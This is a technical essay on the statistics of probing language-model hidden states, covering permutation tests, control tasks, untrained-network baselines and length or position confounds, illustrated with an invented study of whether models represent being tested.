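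A permutation test accounts only for variation in the steps it repeats with each shuffle, and Braun's own protocol also left out a step that mattered. To allow for differences in wording, he subtracted a baseline estimated from a split of the reference questions, and he held that baseline fixed in every shuffle. On real models, re-estimating the baseline with different random splits changed the result more than shuffling the labels did, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. When Braun allowed for this variability, the p-value of the paper's only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

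Refitting for a thousand shuffles, with 32 layers and five folds, requires 160,000 probes. Braun avoids nearly all of this by using ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Once the penalty and folds are set, its held-out scores equal a matrix multiplied by the labels, and the matrix depends only on the hidden states. He computes the matrix once per layer and set of folds, and each shuffle then takes a single multiplication. He estimates that a thousand shuffles for 2,000 questions and 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

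### Which labels can trade places

Shuffling labels across individual prompts is valid only if the prompts are exchangeable. *Multi-level block permutation*, a brain-imaging paper, defines data as exchangeable if rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged when the null hypothesis is true. In the researcher's study, this means that under the null hypothesis, swapping the labels of any two prompts should give a dataset as likely as the real one.

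Rewordings break this condition. Suppose her 100 prompts are ten questions with ten rewordings each, and five of the questions supply all the targets. If she assigns prompts to folds one by one, a probe can classify a held-out prompt by its question and score close to 1, whether or not the model represents tests. When she shuffles the labels prompt by prompt, each question gets a mixture of labels, so identifying the question no longer helps and the shuffled scores drop to about 0.5. She would then report a tiny p-value, although she had shown only that five questions differ from the other five.

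If she instead gives all ten rewordings of a question the same random label, the shuffled scores are also close to 1 and the apparent result disappears. She should still keep each question within one fold. Her 100 prompts count as only ten samples, so there are only 252 ways to assign five questions to each label.

In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained probes to tell whether a piece of evidence favours a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or concerns a different claim. The training set had 144 prompts based on 18 scenarios. In each of 1,000 shuffles, they drew one remapping of the labels for each scenario, applied it to all of that scenario's prompts and refitted the probe. In one test, they also chose the probe's penalty again in every shuffle. Balanced accuracy on 98 separate prompts was between 0.654 and 0.659 in three models, above what the shuffles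 produced.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who treats each token as a data point. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* notes that successive brain scans of one person resemble each other, so only the people are exchangeable in a group study. Likewise, a shuffle should move the labels of all the tokens in a prompt together. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for labels that change from token to token, by exchanging whole label sequences between texts. Each position then keeps its usual mix of labels, and chance level reflects that mix. In a task about nested brackets, for example, the shuffled-label probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, in line with the 0.2423 obtainable from position alone, while the real-label probes reached 1.000.

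Other designs allow labels to be shuffled only within a group. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), a paper on checking statistical software, uses data that arrive in batches. Shuffling labels across batches gave p-values with the wrong distribution even when there was no real difference to detect, and the paper proves that shuffling within each batch is valid.

Matched pairs are the smallest groups of this kind. If every target has its own control, the researcher decides at random for each pair whether to swap the two labels. A swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so statisticians call it a sign flip. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* covers sign flips and shuffles within and between groups. The 16 matched pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* allow 2^16, or 65,536, combinations of swaps.

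Pairing can make a test far more sensitive. Suppose ten controls score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and each control's matched target scores 1 more. An ordinary shuffle mixes the low-scoring pairs with the high-scoring ones, and nearly half of all shuffles produce a gap of 1 or more. With sign flips, only one of the 1,024 combinations produces a gap that large, which gives p = 0.001. Pairing doesn't always help, though, because it allows fewer combinations. With three pairs there are only eight, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 0.125, compared with 0.05 for the 20 splits of six unpaired prompts.

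Without matched pairs, the researcher can divide her prompts into bands of similar length and shuffle labels only within each band. Every shuffle then preserves the relationship between label and band, so a probe that detects length scores about as well on the shuffled labels as on the true ones. If every target is longer than every control and the bands are narrow enough, each band contains only targets or only controls, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is 1. This result is correct, because such data can't show whether the separation comes from length or from something else.

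*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how image models arrange pictures of written words with how text and speech models arrange the same words. Its baselines shuffle words only with others of the same length. Agreement between models exceeds these baselines in every comparison, even for image models that show no sign of grouping words by meaning. The paper attributes much of that agreement to letter shapes, and acknowledges that its shuffles control for length but not for everything else about a word's form.

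| Design | What the researcher shuffles | Possible rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 50 targets and 50 controls, all independent | labels of single prompts | about 10^29 |
| 10 questions with 10 rewordings each, 5 of them targets | labels of whole questions | 252 |
| 16 matched pairs | the two labels within each pair | 65,536 |
| 5 length bands, each with 10 targets and 10 controls | labels within each band | about 2 × 10^26 |

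Similarity scores need care when shuffling, because each one depends on two prompts. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether changing a prompt alters a model's answers by comparing the similarities between answers. They shuffle the answers and recalculate the similarities each time, because similarities that involve the same answer are correlated and shouldn't be shuffled directly.

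Guan (2026) may have made this mistake in *Latent States in Neural Networks*. He trained classifiers on successive periods of online posts and reviews, grouped the periods into phases, and tested whether a classifier works better on other periods from its own phase. He shuffled the labels "same phase" and "different phase" only among pairs of periods equally far apart in time, so that closeness in time couldn't explain the result. But he treated the pairs as independent when shuffling, even though many share a period. The shuffled results therefore probably vary too little, which would make his p-values too small.

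### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known use of random labels in probing has a different purpose. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used them to test whether a successful probe reads information from hidden states or learns the task on its own. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could do well by identifying the word and remembering its usual part of speech.

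Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech. The word keeps that tag wherever it appears. If "river" draws "adverb", then it counts as an adverb in every sentence, including the held-out ones. Grammar is no help here, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

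They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which pass the hidden state through one or more layers of nonlinear units before predicting a tag. The table shows their part-of-speech results in percent.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
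| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two standard probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the multilayer probe can also memorise thousands of arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the probes made them more selective and barely reduced their accuracy. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the control labels, a selectivity of −0.7.

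Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps a probe memorise.

A plain shuffle wouldn't have revealed any of this. It would make "river" an adverb in one sentence and a verb in the next, so memorising the word would be useless on held-out sentences. Every probe, however powerful, would do no better than guessing. Hewitt and Liang draw this distinction themselves: their randomness applies to word types, not to individual examples. A plain shuffle measures what an analysis finds when the labels carry no information, while a control task measures how much the probe can memorise. (Other researchers doubt that memorisation is the right thing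 to correct for, and would rather change the representation than the labels.)

Later papers often use "selectivity" for both the control-task and shuffled-label measures. *Inside the Loop* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang for selectivity, but it subtracts the held-out accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* also cites them and shuffles whole label sequences. With two equally common labels, a probe trained on plainly shuffled labels scores about 0.5 on held-out data. Subtracting that score leaves the ranking of probes by accuracy unchanged, and the result doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the clearer name "shuffled-label control". It shuffles only the training labels and adds a separate classifier that uses only the text.

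The study of test prompts has no direct equivalent of a word type, because each prompt occurs once. The closest equivalent would be to give each question a random label and put rewordings of it in both the training and held-out sets. The score would then measure how well the probe can recognise and memorise questions.

### Position controls in a chain-of-thought study

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapt a control task and a restricted shuffle to hidden states from modern models. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks, writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before each answer. They then inserted hidden states from that reasoning, one at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a hidden state "recovering"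 if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. On average across tasks, 17% of Llama's hidden states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

A linear probe could predict these labels from the hidden state, even for held-out questions. But early positions in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only the hidden state's position in the chain.

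They built two controls around position. The origin control gives each position a fixed random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did for words, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising positions. The within-position control shuffles the true labels among hidden states at the same position, separately in each fold. This preserves each position's success rate but randomises which questions succeed there. The table shows the average AUROC over the 25 tasks, at the layer the paper reports for each model.

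| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can recognise positions to some extent, and the within-position control shows that this helps only a little with the real labels. An unrestricted shuffle would have put chance at 0.5 and Llama's probes 0.336 above it. Their lead over the within-position control is 0.284, so position accounts for roughly 15% of the apparent effect.

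The probe's AUROC was higher than the within-position control's on all 25 tasks in both models, but one of these 50 results is very weak. On causal judgement questions, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of only 0.524, which was 0.042 above the control, with a standard deviation across folds of 0.053.

The control probes were also trained with the penalty chosen for the true labels, which may not suit shuffled ones. This could exaggerate the lead, though it is unlikely to explain most of the 0.28 gap. More seriously, some questions are easier than others, and an easy question may have recovering states all along its chain. The within-position shuffle destroys that pattern, so part of the lead could come from probes that detect easy questions. Shuffling labels within each question would control for difficulty but no longer for position.

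Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested whether a probe trained on one task works better on other tasks of the same type, such as arithmetic or logic. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.710 between tasks of the same type and 0.654 between tasks of different types. These averages come from 600 ordered pairs of tasks, many of which share a task, so Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the types among the 25 tasks rather than among the pairs. This avoids the problem in Guan's test. None of the 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference.

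Probes could find the separation across questions, but the researchers didn't find a single direction that improved answers. For each question, they built a direction from its own recovering and failed states and turned the model's hidden state towards it. This raised Llama's average accuracy when answering immediately from 46% to 85%. That figure doesn't apply to new questions, because the labels used to build each direction depend on the correct answer. When the researchers averaged the directions over a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

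### The hypothesis behind a shuffle

An unrestricted shuffle tests the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the hidden states. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) states this as independence between features and labels. For two sets of prompts, it means target and control hidden states come from the same distribution. A restricted shuffle tests the same hypothesis within each band, pair or position.

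Two sets of scores can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose 10 targets and 90 controls have scores with the same true average, but standard deviations of 3 and 1 respectively. A one-sided permutation test on the difference between averages, with a threshold of 5%, will then give a significant result about 22% of the time. That result is valid evidence that the labels and hidden states are related, because the two sets differ in spread, but it doesn't show that their averages differ. Using groups of equal size largely removes this problem.

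A low p-value also doesn't show what produced the relation between the labels and the hidden states. If the test prompts are longer than the everyday requests, their labels are related to the hidden states through length alone, and the permutation test will correctly reject the null hypothesis. The medical study claimed more than its shuffles can establish when it concluded that its probe reads correctness and "not spurious structure in the hidden states". The EEG study describes the same kind of result more accurately, as evidence that the score depends on the labels but not that it is free of confounding.

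## The case for comparing with untrained networks and simpler representations

Some researchers keep the true labels instead of shuffling them, and replace the hidden states with something simpler, such as token embeddings or the hidden states of an untrained network. The researcher with 50 test prompts and 50 everyday requests would fit the same kind of probe to the real hidden states and to the replacement, then measure how much better it does on the real ones.

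### How much a hidden state can add to its text

The argument for this approach starts from an awkward theorem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, which is how much a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at R. For 50 targets and 50 controls, it is one bit. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after looking at R.

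The data-processing inequality means that no calculation on data can add information about the label. Hidden states are calculated from the text, so they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If different texts always give different hidden states, the calculation is reversible and they can't contain less either. By this measure, the hidden states for the Budapest prompt contain exactly as much information about whether it is a test as the words do, and the researcher knows this before running the model.

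Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts give different hidden states, which seemed safe if one ignores rounding. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) has since proved this for the last token's hidden state, both at random initialisation and after training. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the hard part is computing the text from the state efficiently. Because the proof covers random initialisation, an untrained network also preserves all the information in the prompt, so probing studies can't use mutual information to distinguish it from a trained one.

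Pimentel and colleagues therefore ask how much the hidden state adds to a simpler representation. They define a control function c, which discards part of what the hidden state contains. Theirs recovers the word from its hidden state and then looks up a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. The quantity of interest is the gain:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

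For each estimate of the two terms, they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best, because a weak probe underestimates the information in a representation. The table shows some of their part-of-speech results, in bits, for multilingual BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The control function uses fastText, a method that gives each word one vector regardless of context.

| Language | Entropy of the tags | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain |
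|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. It won in all eleven at labelling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, but the gain was at most 12% of the entropy. The gain also depends on the baseline. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced fastText with vectors that start out arbitrary, the English part-of-speech gain rose from 0.16 to 0.41.

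The negative gains can't be real, because in theory the hidden state contains everything the control function returns. They arise because probes trained on a limited number of words could extract the information more easily from fastText's vectors. So the experiment partly measured ease of extraction, which the theory leaves out. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". They also concede that perfect probes would reveal nothing about BERT, because the gain would then be how much a sentence adds to what a word alone reveals about its part of speech, which is a fact about the language.

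### The dispute over control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word one random tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. In the real task, "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

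The two criteria may be more similar than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and gain have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a probe gives the right answer. Its experiments are less convincing, because the correlation between selectivity measured in accuracy and gain measured in cross-entropy was only 0.09 to 0.16 across three languages. Correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were just as weak, so the choice of measure mattered about as much as the choice of criterion.

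In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reported a more damaging result for control tasks. They compared ordinary probes on OpenAI's GPT-2 with a method that has no separate classifier. This method gives the model 200 trained vectors that serve as an instruction, followed by a sentence and a word from it. The model then predicts the word's part of speech as its next token. They ran every method on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

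| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, control tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. The task is supposed to measure only the probe, because no model can have encoded randomly assigned tags. But when Li and colleagues replaced the trained GPT-2 with an untrained one, control accuracy fell by 24 percentage points for the multilayer probe and 13 for the linear one. To memorise a word's tag, a probe first has to recognise the word, and a trained model's hidden states make that easier. A model that encodes word identity clearly will therefore make any probe look less selective.

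The two baselines rank the methods in opposite orders. Prompting has the lowest selectivity (19.80, against 40.81 for the linear probe), yet it learns the least from an untrained network, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it adds little of its own. However, prompting's 200 vectors act through GPT-2's layers, and random layers may interfere with them, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary probe sits outside the network and doesn't have this problem. Performance on an untrained network therefore doesn't isolate the method's own contribution any better than a control task does.

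### Information that a limited probe can use

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answered the theorem by changing what probing should measure. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is useful to a reader without the key. A language model might likewise do useful work by making a property easier to read, even though it can't add information. They therefore measure usable information, which Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, describes as what we can extract when our means of extracting it are limited. It replaces entropy with the lowest average error that any probe from a chosen family can reach:

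H_V(T | R) = lowest average of −log f(label | R), over all probes f in the family V

The family might be all linear probes. Choosing a family means making a hypothesis about how the model stores the property, and a different family can give a different answer. Under this definition, an untrained network can contain less usable information than a trained one, so comparing them is meaningful again.

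They also changed how to compare with a baseline. The usual method subtracts the baseline's score from the hidden state's score. Conditional probing gives the second probe both representations side by side:

conditional score = score(baseline and hidden state together) − score(baseline alone)

Suppose a probe on the token embeddings classifies 90% of held-out prompts correctly, a probe on layer 14 classifies 85%, and a probe with access to both classifies 97%. Subtracting the embedding probe's accuracy from the layer 14 probe's gives −5 percentage points, which suggests that layer 14 contributes nothing. The conditional score is +7 points, because the layer 14 probe correctly classifies some prompts that the embedding probe gets wrong.

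This settled a question Hewitt and Liang had left open about ELMo. Subtracting the embeddings' score gave 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditioning on the embeddings gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss was information the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the upper layers, but the part that depends on context persisted into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers for named entities or sentiment.

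The method credits the hidden state with everything the chosen probe can't read from the baseline. If the baseline is an average of token embeddings, it contains no information about word order. The method will then credit layer 14 with any difference in word order between tests and requests, as well as with any real representation of tests.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had not corrected for the number of brain locations they tested. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has the same weakness on a larger scale. In their opening example, they gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a BERT model with random weights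 and averaged its hidden states over the tokens. Several principal components correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a simple probe reached what they call "nontrivial" accuracy on held-out sentences.

Méloux and colleagues call the correlations spurious, and with many components to test, some will correlate with any set of labels by chance. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss, and it isn't really a dead-salmon result, because a random BERT processes the text, whereas a dead fish doesn't process photographs. BERT's hidden states depend on every word, including words such as "awful" that reveal the sentiment, so a shuffled-label test on that probe would correctly show that labels and hidden states are related. It would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned about sentiment, because this copy was untrained.

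To prevent that mistake, Méloux and colleagues propose a test that works like the permutation test but replaces each shuffle with a randomised network. The formula for the p-value is the same, except that b now counts the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. They tried it on three tasks, with 20 random networks in each:

- For the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The effect size relative to those networks did rise in the later layers.
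- For parts of speech in 500 sentences, only the middle layers still beat the random networks, and the effect sizes were much smaller than against a baseline that always guesses the commonest tag.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, they used the small language model Pythia-160m and randomised its layers but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone already predicted location far better than guessing. The trained layers improved on the random ones only slightly, but by the end the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

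The effect size in the last result can mislead because random networks of the same design score almost identically, so even a slight improvement amounts to many standard deviations. For the sentiment result, the smallest possible p-value with 20 random networks is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single random network that matches the trained one raises it to 0.095. BERT's failure to pass is therefore weak evidence that it contains nothing learned about sentiment.

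Méloux and colleagues list several nulls besides full randomisation. Each preserves different parts of the model, so the same separation can pass one and fail another.

| Null | What it preserves | What a higher real score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | texts and hidden states | the labels are related to the hidden states |
| All weights random | architecture, texts and labels | training made a difference |
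| Random layers, trained embeddings | what the model learned about single tokens | training the layers made a difference |
| One block of layers random | the rest of the trained network | training that block made a difference |
| Partly trained checkpoint | what the model had learned by then | later training made a difference |
| Random rotation of the hidden states | all distances and angles | single coordinates have a meaning of their own |

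Random rotation is the wrong baseline for most separation statistics because it leaves the distance between group averages, the cosine similarity and the silhouette score unchanged. A linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights also performs the same after rotation. Random rotation is useful for testing claims about individual coordinates.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) claims that small sets of coordinates identify particular features of a token. It repeated its search on untrained versions of three models. The average AUROC was 0.60 to 0.68 in the untrained versions and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones, so the right baseline was well above 0.5. The paper used only one random initialisation per model, so the spread of those baselines is unknown.

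### Why random weights keep prompts apart

An untrained network gives every token in its vocabulary a random vector. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so they identify tokens about as well as trained vectors do. Each layer adds its output to a running sum that still includes the original vector, and random weights roughly preserve the differences between inputs. *The Signs Were Always There* attributes its above-chance scores to these properties.

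Suppose each prompt in the invented study has 20 tokens, the embeddings are random with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, and the researcher averages them. The sentence "The following question is part of a test." accounts for nine of the tokens in every target prompt. Those nine tokens shift the targets' mean by √(9 × 4,096)/20, or 9.6. If the other tokens are all different, the prompts in each group have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 in the direction of the shift, so the two sets would separate almost perfectly without any layers or training. A control prompt that contains one of the nine tokens, such as "a", would move only a ninth of the way towards the targets.

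Having the same final token in every prompt doesn't prevent this. Attention with random weights roughly averages the earlier tokens, so a trace of the words reaches the last position too.

*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) unexpectedly found that averaged word vectors also predict a sentence's length 45% to 65% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. This is probably because averaging more vectors brings the result closer to their common centre. Summing the vectors instead makes length even easier to recover, because any component they share grows with each token.

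The hidden states of untrained transformers can also carry information about position. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, studied transformers with random weights and no built-in signal for position. A token late in the text attends to more tokens than an early one, so its attention output averages more vectors and varies less. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) found a second cue in such networks, which is that neighbouring tokens get similar vectors. Neither cue reveals position perfectly. Under last-token pooling, the final token's position equals the prompt's length, so an untrained network can separate long prompts from short ones.

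These features alone can account for an impressive result. Researchers had found that even an untrained GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, helped to predict people's brain activity as they read. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) attributed 98.4% of the network's predictive power in one experiment, and 100% in another, to each sentence's length and its position in the passage.

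The untrained network also needs to be the same size as the trained one. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025), larger untrained models predicted several sets of reading times and brain scans better than smaller ones. Comparing a large trained model with a small untrained one would therefore make an improvement that comes partly from extra dimensions look like an effect of training alone.

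### What beating an untrained network establishes

If a trained network separates the prompts better than an untrained network of the same design, training caused the improvement. But training changes many things at once, and any of them could be the reason.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) call a property "decodable" if a probe can extract it, and "emergent" only if the trained layers contribute something that random layers don't. They study who did what to whom, using the task of marking the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?" They trained four small models on Wikipedia text, then froze the layers and trained only the embeddings and a linear output. For the baseline, they trained the same parts around random layers. The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct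 answer.

| Parameters in the layers | Random layers | Pre-trained layers, frozen | All parameters trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Pre-training adds 12 to 19 points at every size, far more than the variation between random seeds. This is good evidence that the layers learned something useful for the task, but weaker evidence that they learned semantic roles. A model that had learned only where noun phrases begin and end would mark answers more cleanly and could also beat random layers. The baseline can't distinguish these two explanations, though Griffiths and Musolesi have separate evidence from disabling neurons that respond to particular roles.

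The invented study has the same problem. Training teaches a model to recognise exam language, questions, polite requests and page layouts, and the study's two sets of prompts differ in several of these. Devbunova's probe, which responded to the layout of a benchmark, would probably have beaten an untrained network too.

Failing to beat an untrained network is just as hard to interpret. If every target contains the words "part of a test", random vectors already separate the prompts almost perfectly, and a trained model has little room to do better even if it represents tests in great detail. To fix this, the researcher would have to rewrite the prompts so that the words alone no longer identify the targets, since choosing a better comparison network wouldn't help.

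## Why shuffled labels miss differences in length, template and order

In the invented study, the label "target" is correlated with the property the researcher cares about, but also with every other difference between her test prompts and everyday requests. Shuffling the labels removes both correlations. If the true labels outscore the shuffled ones, the gap comes from the property, the other differences or both, but the comparison can't show which.

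Consider a case that involves no concept at all. The target prompts average 60 tokens and the control prompts 40, and both sets of lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The model has no representation of tests, but one coordinate of its hidden states tracks prompt length. The length of a random target minus the length of a random control averages 20 tokens, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

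AUROC = Φ(20 / 14.1) ≈ 0.92

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Labels | Average length of "targets" | Average length of "controls" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 tokens | 40 tokens | 0.92 |
| Shuffled | about 50 tokens | about 50 tokens | 0.5 on average |

Each shuffled group is a random mixture of long and short prompts, so shuffling removes the difference in length as well as the original grouping. With 50 prompts of each kind, 0.92 is about seven standard deviations above the shuffled average, and 1,000 shuffles would almost certainly give the smallest possible p-value.

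If the two sets had equal lengths and the coordinate tracked tests instead, with the same gap relative to its spread, the AUROC column would be exactly the same. The permutation test uses only hidden states and labels, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Shuffling within narrow bands of length would distinguish them, but a researcher would have to suspect length already to try it.

Collecting more prompts makes it easier to mistake a difference in length for real separation. If the targets averaged 51 tokens and the controls 50, the AUROC would be only 0.53, but with 2,000 prompts of each kind, that would still be three standard deviations above chance.

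### How length gets into hidden states

Length can separate the sets only if it differs between the labels and is reflected in the hidden states. Length is often correlated with the label. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than accurate ones, and that simple length statistics often detect them as well as more elaborate methods. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicts, with an AUROC of 0.657, whether a model's code will be correct. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), a text's token count has a correlation of 0.810 with the number of propositions it contains.

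The correlation between length and hallucination can change sign from one dataset to another. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) reports correlations of +0.70 on the HaluEval benchmark and −0.21 on MedHallu. A score that only tracked length would look like a good detector on HaluEval and rank MedHallu's answers the wrong way round.

Under last-token pooling, any trace of the final token's position is also a trace of length. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which are designed so that attention compares two tokens by the distance between them, regardless of where they stand in the text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show how absolute position gets in anyway. One source is the formula for attention weights:

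weight of token j for token i = exp(match of i and j) / sum of exp(match of i and k) over every token k up to i

The sum has 40 terms at the 40th token and 60 at the 60th, so if every match were equal, each weight would be 1/40 and 1/60 respectively. The hidden states themselves are the other source, because the first token can attend only to itself, and later tokens draw on the result.

Ruscio and colleagues found about as much of this positional signal in random tokens as in ordinary text, so it doesn't depend on meaning. It was strongest in the first five positions and small after the first 25, so it should matter more for prompts of 10 and 20 tokens than for prompts of 40 and 60.

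Position can also matter over much longer distances. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 4 Scout the same block of 2,048 tokens 64 times in a row. The hidden states near the end of the block differed between copies, and they differed more in later layers. They attribute this to rotary embeddings. But the distances between tokens are the same within every copy, so rotation alone couldn't cause a difference if tokens attended only to others in the same copy. Tokens in later copies may have attended to earlier copies, and some of this model's layers don't use rotary embeddings.

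Mean pooling reveals length even without positional information. Suppose every prompt, target or control, contains the same nine tokens of chat formatting, and one coordinate is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. After averaging, the coordinate equals 9 divided by the number of tokens, which is 0.225 for a 40-token prompt and 0.15 for a 60-token one. The coordinate decreases as length increases, so a probe that reverses its sign ranks the prompts exactly by length and gets the AUROC of 0.92 from the example above.

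Averaging over more tokens also reduces how widely the points scatter. If token vectors varied independently, with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, averages of 40 tokens would lie about 10.1 from their common centre and averages of 60 tokens about 8.3. An energy distance or a nonlinear probe can detect this difference, but a linear probe can't. The effect is probably weaker in practice. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) finds that in modern text encoders, the token vectors within a text cluster together, and averaging can't reduce variation that all of a text's tokens share. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the averaged vectors of long texts lie close together mainly because long texts change subject, with length itself a secondary cause. If so, matching lengths won't remove the effect when one set of prompts covers more subjects per prompt than the other.

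Some scores skip pooling and use all of a prompt's token vectors at a layer, arranged as a matrix with one row per token. The rank of that matrix, the number of independent directions in it, can't exceed the number of tokens. *D-Score* (2026) detects hallucinations by counting the directions whose strength is above a relative threshold. Its score can reach 60 for a 60-token text but only 40 for a 40-token one, and the paper acknowledges that the score may partly reflect length. Dahlem and colleagues describe a similar problem in LLM-Check, an earlier detector that averages the log eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. The way LLM-Check centres the data makes that average depend on log(n − 1), where n is the number of tokens.

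Prompts of equal length can still need answers of different lengths. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes on the last prompt token to predict the length of the model's answer. For Qwen3-32B on school maths problems, the probe's predictions were off by 49.5 tokens on average, compared with 69.9 for a constant guess. The question about Budapest needs a one-word answer and the email to the landlord needs several sentences, so the two could separate by expected answer length even if the researcher trimmed both prompts to the same number of tokens.

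### Traces of template and style

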